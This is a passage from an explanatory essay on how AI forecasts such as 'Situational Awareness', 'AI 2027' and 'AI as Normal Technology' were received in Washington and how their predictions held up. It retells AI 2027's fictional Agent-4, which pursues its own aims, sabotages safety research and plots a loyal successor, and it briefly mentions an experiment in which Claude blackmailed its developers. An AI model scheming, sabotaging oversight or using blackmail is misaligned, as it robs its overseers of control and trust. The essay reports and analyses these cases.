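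The essay could have influenced the commission's report, because it appeared four months before the commission finished updating the report in October. But the commission was already looking at the subject. In February 2024 it had held a hearing on competition with China in emerging technologies (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, 2024). Kuiken had also been a national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, who organised the Senate's private forums on AI in 2023. And the Manhattan Project is a standard comparison for any large American technology programme. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" on military technology.

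The recommendation also omits what Aschenbrenner cared about most, which was protecting the laboratories from spies and keeping control of the resulting system. If Kuiken did take the idea from the essay, he adopted the race without the precautions. Drafts or messages from the summer of 2024 could settle whether he did, but none are public.

### The Energy Department and the Genesis Mission

The Manhattan Project comparison spread within the new administration. In April 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" as his department identified 16 federal sites for possible data centres. The department had its own reason to make the comparison, because its national laboratories grew out of the original project.

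On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train scientific models on the data, and build AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had to list at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days and demonstrate a first working version of the platform within 270 days.

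Apart from the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission has little in common with The Project. The order does not cite the essay, set AGI as a goal, merge the AI laboratories or put the government in command of them. Companies take part as suppliers and research partners. The order's contents also have a source older than the essay, a plan that the national laboratories published in 2023 after holding workshops in 2022 on using AI for science, energy and security. These facts rule out the essay as the origin of the Genesis Mission. It may have made officials more comfortable with talk of a national AI effort, but Wright and Trump could have made the Manhattan Project comparison without it.

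### A forecaster with a fund

Aschenbrenner launched an AGI-focused investment fund alongside the essay and gave it the same name. By 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Critics see a conflict of interest. If readers believed that companies would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, shares in the suppliers would rise. If Congress followed his advice, the government would also become a customer of those suppliers.

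Aschenbrenner was open about his financial interest. He wrote in the essay that he had bet heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023, and that the coming boom was "still not even close to fully priced in". The early bet suggests that he believed the forecast before he had a fund to promote, so the conflict of interest is a better reason to be wary of his policy advice than to doubt his sincerity. He recommended faster permits, more gas power and vast public spending, all of which would help companies that a fund like his might own.

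### Did he stretch the trend lines too far?

Researchers had good evidence that models improve steadily on tests as effective compute grows, but much less evidence about how test scores relate to doing a job. GPT-4, for example, could pass most high-school exams but could not do the jobs that many high-school students have. Aschenbrenner conceded that comparing AI with children was "difficult and flawed", yet his date for AGI depends on the comparison, because his method has no other way to estimate how many orders of magnitude of effective compute an automated researcher requires. Sceptics also doubted that chatbots would become useful agents soon, because giving them much longer documents had helped less than expected.

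Aschenbrenner also treated a shortage of training data as a serious threat to his forecast, writing that there was "a very real chance things stall out". Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens, while a cleaned-up copy of much of the internet held about 30 trillion, and academics had found that reusing the same text soon stops helping.

He replied by pointing to the sceptics' past forecasts. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them and forecasters expected slow progress. A year later the figure was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%. The sceptics' poor forecasts don't show that the trend would continue. But he had also suggested a way around the shortage of data, by training models through trial and error to reason for longer. OpenAI released its first model of that kind, o1, three months after the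 essay.

AGI by 2027 was therefore a defensible possibility in June 2024, and his usual phrase for it, "strikingly plausible", was nearly right. Elsewhere he overstated his case, writing that "we will have superintelligence" by the end of the decade and calling The Project inevitable, although he had said that his error bars were large. He also claimed that his forecast required only a belief in straight lines on a graph, but it also required a belief about what those lines measured.

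### Does talk of a race start one?

The objection to the policy advice is that announcing a race encourages a rival to join it. Dan Hendrycks, who had organised the extinction statement, made this case with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argued that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would work only if rivals did nothing while the United States built a weapon that could dominate them, and that China would have strong reasons to spy on the project, sabotage it or even attack its data centres. They proposed accepting a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power knows that a bid for sole control would provoke sabotage. They still wanted the United States to compete in chips and military AI.

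Critics also said the commission had not shown that there was a race to join. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). But the critics found that the commission's full report, almost 800 pages long, mentioned AGI only where it recommended pursuing it. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 was mostly about industry. The critics recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union had four that could reach America, while the United States had dozens, but the warnings helped to justify a large build-up.

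Aschenbrenner did not think the Chinese government was making an all-out effort yet, but he expected it to notice AGI as revenues rose and enormous data centres went up, whatever Americans wrote. He thought a head start would then help the United States. Two months after the commission's report, DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese company was further along than many Americans had assumed, which was the surprise Kuiken had warned about. However, one company's good model is not evidence that the Chinese government was racing to AGI.

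The mechanism Hendrycks and his co-authors describe is plausible, but hard to attribute to one essay. American controls on chip exports, which began in October 2022, gave Beijing a far more concrete reason to think it was in a race. The effect in the United States is easier to see. By 2025 officials of both parties were speaking of AI as a race, which made it harder for anyone to propose slowing down. The essay was one of many contributors to this, along with the lobbying against state laws and Andreessen's declaration of a "Sputnik moment". "AI 2027", a widely read scenario from April 2025, also made the race central, but presented it as a danger.

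### The forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner gave dates and numbers, so readers can check him more easily than most authors of alarm or hype texts.

| Forecast in June 2024 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models beat GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, within a generation or two | OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% in December 2024; he had put experts in the field at about 80% | Hit |
| Nvidia's revenue for 2025 passes $200 billion, when most analysts expected $120–130 billion | Nvidia reported about $216 billion for the year to January 2026 | Hit |
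| OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of about $10 billion a year by early 2025 | It did so in June 2025 | A few months late |
| World investment in AI reaches about $500 billion in 2026 | Early in the year Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone planned about that much capital spending, most of it for AI | Hit |
| AI outpaces many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Frontier models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more | Hit |

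Aschenbrenner's correct predictions about spending show that he understood the industry's plans better than most financial analysts did. They are weaker evidence for his AGI forecast, because investors can put large sums into a technology that disappoints them.

His electricity figures look much too high. He projected that AI would use power equal to 5% of American electricity production in 2026, 20% in 2028 and 100% in 2030. American power stations produce about 4,300 terawatt-hours a year. All the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is less than a quarter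 of what he expected AI alone to need. His 2026 figure is harder to judge because few statistics separate AI from other computing.

He was more accurate in predicting that a shortage of power would hold companies back. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, worrying in October 2025 that he might have chips in storage that he "can't plug in". But chips remained scarce too. Sam Altman had said in February 2025 that OpenAI was out of them, and the agency lists chip packaging and memory among the limits on growth, along with delays in connecting data centres to the grid.

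The central forecast of "Situational Awareness" is that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated from ratings by its own models that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Full automation is much more difficult, because the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over, but at this pace the 2027 date no longer looks far-fetched.

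Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reviewed the predictions in May and found most of the technical ones right or on track and most of the political ones unfulfilled. The prediction about leaks, whose 24 months ended in June 2026, may never be settled, because a successful theft could stay secret. Aschenbrenner expected the American laboratories to lead by years if they kept their secrets, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. Theft could explain the small gap, but so could the skill of Chinese researchers, who have published many of their own methods.

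"Situational Awareness" predicts the Project for 2027 or 2028. As of December 2026, the leading American laboratories are still separate companies competing for customers, and the Genesis Mission is a customer and partner of several of them.

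## The "AI 2027" scenario and its readers in government

On 3 April 2025, ten months after "Situational Awareness", another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a forecast in which AI soon takes over AI research. Kokotajlo had left the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the forecast as a story with dates. Within two months, the vice president of the United States said he had read it.

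### The story and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In mid-2025 it and its rivals sell AI agents that can order a burrito but often bungle longer tasks. In early 2026 OpenBrain's researchers use a model called Agent-1 to speed up their own work. China starts to nationalise its AI research that summer, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights of Agent-2.

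By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company has trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, and can reward honesty only where somebody can check the answer. As a result, Agent-4 has its own aims, sabotages safety research and intends to design a successor loyal to itself. Researchers find circumstantial evidence of this, and in October a whistleblower gives their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while China's leading company is two months behind.

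The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and by mid-2030 AI kills everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain isolates Agent-4 and builds systems whose reasoning people can read, and a very small group of humans keeps control of superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommended neither ending. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation.

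Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the AI 2027 team's material to make it entertaining. The team had run about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

### How AI speeds up AI research in the model

The forecast depends on the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments, so it is much lower than the speedup AI brings to writing code.

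| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

In the model, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, so if they improve 10 times as fast, total progress is (10 + 1) ÷ 2, or about five times as fast as normal. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as normal because it lacks the computing power to test all their ideas. Aschenbrenner had allowed for the same bottleneck.

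The team dated each milestone by estimating how long human researchers would take to reach it from the previous one, then shortening that time to account for AI's help. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. The team thought this sequence could plausibly run five times slower or faster, so a year of changes in the story might take five years or ten weeks.

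### Why readers remembered one date

Unlike a probability distribution over the arrival of AGI, a story gives readers something to picture, with causes, characters and a month for each event, and journalists can retell it. Detail also makes a forecast feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more probable than a deadly flood anywhere in North America, although any flood of the first kind is also one of the second.

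Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted this trade-off. He said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific case is valuable even if the case is unlikely. This is a good argument for writing scenarios, because an official who has to say what the government would do in February 2027 after a theft of model weights may discover that nobody has a plan.

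Readers mistake the illustration for the prediction. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the team's modal year, the single most likely one. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later because many of the remaining possibilities lay in the 2030s. Alexander explained this on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that it was one of many possible futures.

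However, "AI 2027" was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. Its title included the year, and it called the scenario a "best guess" and gave predictive accuracy as its goal. The front of the website had no note about modes and medians until November 2025.

### Vance and the House committee

AI Futures Project (2025) counted about a million visitors to the website and said that people at influential organisations had attended its talks. By September it had raised about $4.5 million from a charitable fund and private donors. Andreessen would see that income as a financial motive for warning about AI, though it is far smaller than the sums at stake for investors who argued the other way.

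JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo shortly before, asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not do the same.

Some readers thought Vice President Vance's reply showed the scenario had failed, since he had immediately brought up the arms race. Others were encouraged that he had not dismissed a pause, given that Washington had treated most new technologies as contests with China for a decade. Both readings are fair because the story supports both. OpenBrain's haste leads to disaster, but it does have a rival two months behind. Vance's reply doesn't show that the scenario changed his mind, and the administration did not become more cautious in the following months, when it supported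 a moratorium on state AI laws.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party discussed concerns closer to the scenario's at a hearing on 25 June. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about automated AI research and Jill Tokuda asked whether a country could lose control of its own systems. A witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, told members that the United States was in both a commercial race with China and a race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and comply with the law.

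The transcript of *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, points to influences other than *AI 2027*. Krishnamoorthi illustrated the danger of AI with a clip from *The Matrix* and a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. According to Transformer, another member brought up a recent experiment in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed its developers. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had praised *AI 2027*, was also a witness, so members could have encountered its ideas indirectly. The timing is consistent with the scenario having influenced Krishnamoorthi's bill, but there is no stronger evidence that it did.

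### Errors in the timeline model

The main technical criticism of "AI 2027" concerned its predicted date for a superhuman coder. The team started from work by METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. If the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person years.

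One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the length of tasks AI can do would take 10% less time than the one before. A critic who examined the code in June 2025 showed how strongly this assumption affected the forecast. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. The infinite series adds up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, so the curve reaches infinitely long tasks by about August 2028, even if AI can do only very short ones at the start. Measurements of today's AI therefore give the forecast little support, because it hardly depends on how capable AI is today.

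The team had a reason to expect acceleration. People can work on a project for years, so an AI that matched them at everything would have no upper limit on task length, whereas steady doubling would always leave a finite limit. But this reasoning does not show when the acceleration begins or why it should be 10%.

The group made several corrections and marked them on the *AI 2027* website. In July 2025 it announced changes that pushed back the model's median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. In December it replaced a widely shared graph because it had generated the original curve incorrectly, and at the end of the month it published a new model. The errors mattered because the graphs and appendices gave the story much of its authority. The broader claim that a superhuman coder was a serious possibility in 2027 did not depend on the incorrect curve.

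### Later dates, then earlier ones

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes a table of Kokotajlo's median forecasts for AGI made up to August 2025. The later estimates in the table are mostly for an "automated coder", a milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

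| Date of estimate | What Kokotajlo or the group expected |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI in 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI in 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI at the end of 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | An intelligence explosion in 2027 |

Newspapers reported the later dates as a postponed apocalypse. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although the update had changed a forecast about coding and did not estimate when AI might destroy humanity. David Sacks had already been using missed forecasts to dismiss "doomers".

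The forecasts then reversed direction. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his forecast date for an automated coder more than a year earlier, and Lifland made a similar change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

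The group has revised its forecast in both directions, as forecasters should when evidence changes, and this counts against the suspicion that it always picks the most frightening date. But a range that moves by two years in fifteen months is a poor basis for a law that takes effect on a fixed date. A government would do better to prepare for several arrival dates than to adopt the latest median.

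### The authors' scorecard

In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Coding scores were the clearest miss. In the scenario, the best model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. But the test was flawed, because many of the checks OpenAI had audited rejected correct solutions, as the company said in February 2026 and Epoch AI recounted in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later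 than in the scenario. The leading American companies were closer together than in the scenario, where OpenBrain led its rivals by three to nine months.

The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, and a simple mean of all 15 gives 75%. Kokotajlo and Lifland reported a lower figure because they gave each category equal weight. METR's task lengths grew at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve that readers saw in April 2025.

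They calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the story's speed, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The group has not published a similar scorecard for 2026, but one of its predictions for the year, that the leading company would be worth $2.5 trillion, is easy to check. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion when its shares closed their first day of trading on 19 November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. At prices on 4 December, it was worth about $2.2 trillion, according to Fortune. Valuations were well behind the scenario a year earlier but have nearly caught up.

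### AI research by late 2026

Most of the scenario's later events depend on AI doing AI research, and the evidence on this changed quickly during 2026. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. By the time of the scorecard, Anthropic's technical staff were reporting that AI roughly doubled their coding speed.

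In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August.

None of these figures is a progress multiplier. Forty-five times as much code does not mean 45 times as much progress, for the same reason that OpenBrain's enormous workforce speeds up its algorithmic progress only fourfold. When an AI leads a piece of work under human supervision, people still choose the overall direction. "AI 2027" forecasts a multiplier of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and the number of lines of code can neither confirm nor rule that out.

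Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, is a more direct measure of results. In November OpenAI published a record of its models' loss on the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. AI-led research may be one cause, but larger training runs and better data could also have contributed, so the sevenfold figure is not a multiplier for AI-led research either.

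The scenario also predicted which skills AI would acquire last. Its Agent-2 runs experiments nearly as well as the best humans, but its "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth running, only matches that of a below-average OpenBrain scientist. Two studies from August 2026 fit this pattern. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models, and the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, and none did clearly better than chance.

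AI has become very good at research where a score measures progress, but it remains poor at judging what to research. If that judgment proves hard to train, the jump from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher could take much longer than the five months it takes in "AI 2027". Still, the pace of AI progress in 2026 makes the scenario look much less far-fetched than it did on its first anniversary.

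### "AI as Normal Technology"

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the best-known argument for the opposite view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they meant that AI would change society through the same slow processes as those technologies and that people could stay in control of it, not that its effects would be small.

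Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between inventing AI methods, developing products from them and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that adopts an AI product must test it, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise its work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's largest economic effects to take decades too, and expected people to spend more and more of their work directing and checking AI.

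They also doubted that superintelligence was a useful concept. They argued that the power people give a system is what matters, and that companies can limit that power with audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs even if the system is very capable. They wanted governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and opposed restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

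"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, became the standard reply to *AI 2027*, and *The New Yorker* contrasted the two in May 2025. Its reach among policymakers is harder to establish, because nobody of Vance's rank appears to have described reading it. Opponents of regulation had obvious reasons to like the title, but Narayanan and Kapoor supported transparency rules and incident reporting, which the American administration was in no hurry to impose. Similar opinions in Washington are at best weak evidence of the essay's influence.

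The AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", and later that year the two sides wrote a joint statement, which the AI Futures Project posted as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, that nobody had solved alignment and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagreed about whether one was likely. Automating AI research will not produce an explosion if the research needs the same slow contact with the outside world as medicine does, but hospitals' caution will not slow the research down if a laboratory can do most of it on its own computers.

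Narayanan and Kapoor made few predictions with dates, so there has been less chance to prove them wrong. One testable prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The ten best bots statistically tied with a team of ten professionals, finishing 0.26 points per question behind, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025, so the trend is against the prediction, though it has not yet been proved wrong.

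Their account of adoption has held up better. The scorecard found that general-purpose agents struggled to win users in 2025, as both camps had expected. The rapid change at Anthropic is also compatible with the essay, because AI companies are unusually willing to rebuild their work around AI. However, it makes the essay less reassuring, because an intelligence explosion would start at those companies.

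### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

On 9 July 2026, Kokotajlo's group published another detailed scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), this time as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, called "Plan A", the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise arrive.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two governments agree to a slowdown that each can verify. Companies publish their AI research, keeping only the model weights secret, so that outsiders can check their safety work and dozens of firms around the world can catch up. Development continues in small steps, giving researchers time to solve alignment and governments time to deal with lost jobs. To discourage cheating, the powers accept what the scenario calls "mutually assured compute destruction", an idea close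 to the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025.

Publishing the research is the most debatable part of the plan. It would make a secret bid for power harder and let more people look for errors, but it would also help a government that broke the agreement. The plan therefore depends heavily on verification and on both powers preferring a shared slowdown to a lead.

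The essay's opening also says of *AI 2027* that "we predicted" extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In 2025 the authors had called the story one of many possible futures, and they spent a year correcting readers who treated it as a firm prediction. The essay describes it in much the same way as those readers did.

Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, rejected the assumption that superintelligence would destroy humanity. The newsletter Faster, Please! argued that one plainly absurd premise was reason enough to dismiss a whole scenario. That rule is too strict for a plan, since a legislature could require companies to disclose their research without accepting any prediction about 2040. Axios' *First look* pointed to more practical obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China, though it noted that the Trump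 administration had just come around to the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo told Axios that the right policy was still worth recommending to an audience that would probably not listen.

The group followed the essay with smaller proposals that did not need a treaty. In August it published tentative ideas for American regulation under the title "How to pace the US frontier", and in November a scheme for slowing progress by changing how companies divide their computing power. Kokotajlo also testified before the Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project. A resignation thread had made slowing AI down a national topic that month, so the scenarios may have led the subcommittee to invite him without prompting the hearing itself.

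## The February 2026 essays on jobs and the economy

The two most widely discussed AI essays of February 2026 were about office jobs rather than superintelligence. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X on 10 February. It drew more than 80 million views in about a week, according to Advisor Perspectives' *AI panic ignores important evidence* (2026). The view count doesn't show how many people read the essay, but Shumer said friends outside the technology industry had told him it was being shared in their offices. On 22 February Citrini Research, which sells an investment newsletter, published a fictional memo from June 2028 about an economic crisis caused by AI. Share prices fell the next day, and several commentators partly blamed the memo.

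### Shumer's evidence

In *Something big is happening in AI*, the shorter version of his essay that Fortune published, Shumer (2026) asked readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. He thought society was at the same stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

He relied mostly on his own experience. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to find that the AI had written and tested it, usually perfectly. He said he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job, and that people in law, finance, medicine and other fields were about to have the same experience. He said the people building AI expected this within one to five years. In the original he added that he thought "less" was more likely, but Fortune's version has only a vaguer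 remark about more disruption coming soon.

Shumer's longer essay, *something big is happening* (2026), also claimed that recursive self-improvement had begun. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and said that early versions helped to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. This was good evidence that AI was helping with AI research, but people were still running the research. Shumer repeated a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The essay is both an alarm text and a hype text, because Shumer also promised cures for major diseases.

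Shumer's main outside measurement was METR's work on the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Shumer had left out the success rate, which is only 50% for METR's headline figure. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) noted that the tasks are also limited to programming and AI research, and that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported similar trends on other sets of software tasks but warned that its model of progress could still be substantially wrong.

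The success rate matters because a model that fails half the time is useful to a programmer who can test the result in a minute, but much less so to someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. But Marcus set too high a standard when he wrote that no AI could reliably do every five-hour task without error, because no person can do that either.

### How he wrote it and what he stood to gain

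Shumer used AI to write the essay and said so. In an Intelligencer interview, reposted by QOSHE as *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), he said he wanted to write something his parents could understand. He gave a model articles he admired, told it where he agreed and disagreed, and had it interview him. He spent more than an hour on the first round of questions, repeated the process until he had a long file of his opinions, and used AI to work on the phrasing. He argued that if an essay written with AI's help got millions of views, it was "clearly good enough". Those views are evidence that AI can help write popular prose, but not that the prose is accurate.

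Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* described a public argument over whether the essay was a warning or an advertisement. OthersideAI makes HyperWrite, an AI writing assistant, and Shumer also invests in AI, so he could expect to gain from a larger market and a larger following. He told readers to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT, neither of which is his product, and to follow him on X for advice on the best models. Marcus also had doubts because other people had failed to reproduce the results Shumer once announced for a model of his own.

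### Is programming a special case?

Shumer's forecast assumes that other professions will follow programming about a year later. He told the Intelligencer that laboratories had concentrated on code, and that other skills, such as legal work, would catch up in the next models. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, offered a different reason for the delay. A computer can check code, because bad code often fails to run or fails its tests, and laboratories can use those results to train the next model. Nobody has a comparable automatic test for a legal argument or a treatment plan, so laboratories have to pay professionals to judge the answers.

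This is the best objection to the essay, since it explains why progress could be slower elsewhere even if everything Shumer wrote about his own job was true. Kahn did acknowledge that models released before February had already matched human experts in a range of fields on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. He discounted the result because experts agreed with one another about the answers only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. He treated this as if a third of the work might be bad, but experts can disagree about which of two good reports is better, so the rate of disagreement doesn't show how much of the work is bad.

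Kahn also thought banks, hospitals and law firms would be slow to give AI agents access to their systems. He had predicted that AI would transform knowledge work by 2029, so he disagreed with Shumer more about how quickly and completely AI would automate work than about whether it would.

### From layoffs to mortgages

The second essay, Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), grew out of a question from the investor Alap Shah, who is credited as co-author. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, AI has done everything its investors hoped for, but in June 2028 American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

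In the memo, the crisis starts at software companies. Their customers can now build similar programs with AI, so they demand discounts. The customers are also cutting staff, and a client that employs 15% fewer people cancels 15% of its software licences. The software companies respond by laying off their own workers and buying more AI. One example is a firm that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million even though its AI budget has quadrupled. Spending on AI keeps growing in a recession because it lets companies cut their total costs.

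AI agents also shop for people. They compare every delivery app, renegotiate insurance and avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments. This ruins companies that made money from customers' impatience or habit.

Laid-off professionals then spend less, so firms that sell to consumers lose revenue. To protect their profits, those firms replace more staff with AI, which starts the cycle again. The memo uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't reach households as wages.

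In the last stage of the memo's scenario, the damage spreads to the financial system. Private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would renew every year. When those companies default, some of the losses fall on life insurers that the fund managers own, and so on the savings of ordinary households. Mortgages worth $13 trillion are also at risk. Unlike many borrowers in 2008, who could never afford their loans, these borrowers have good credit records, but they lose the incomes the banks relied on. Tax receipts fall just as more people need help from the government.

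### Would spending collapse?

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman argued that AI might destroy whole industries but not total demand. If AI greatly raises productivity, he wrote, prices fall and people who keep their jobs can afford to buy more. He could think of only one way for AI to cause a recession, which was for the losers to carry so much debt that they cut spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He said there was no evidence of that. Citrini's chapters on private credit and mortgages, which Krugman did not discuss, make a case of this kind. They show that the debts are large, but not that the people and firms most exposed to AI owe unusually large amounts.

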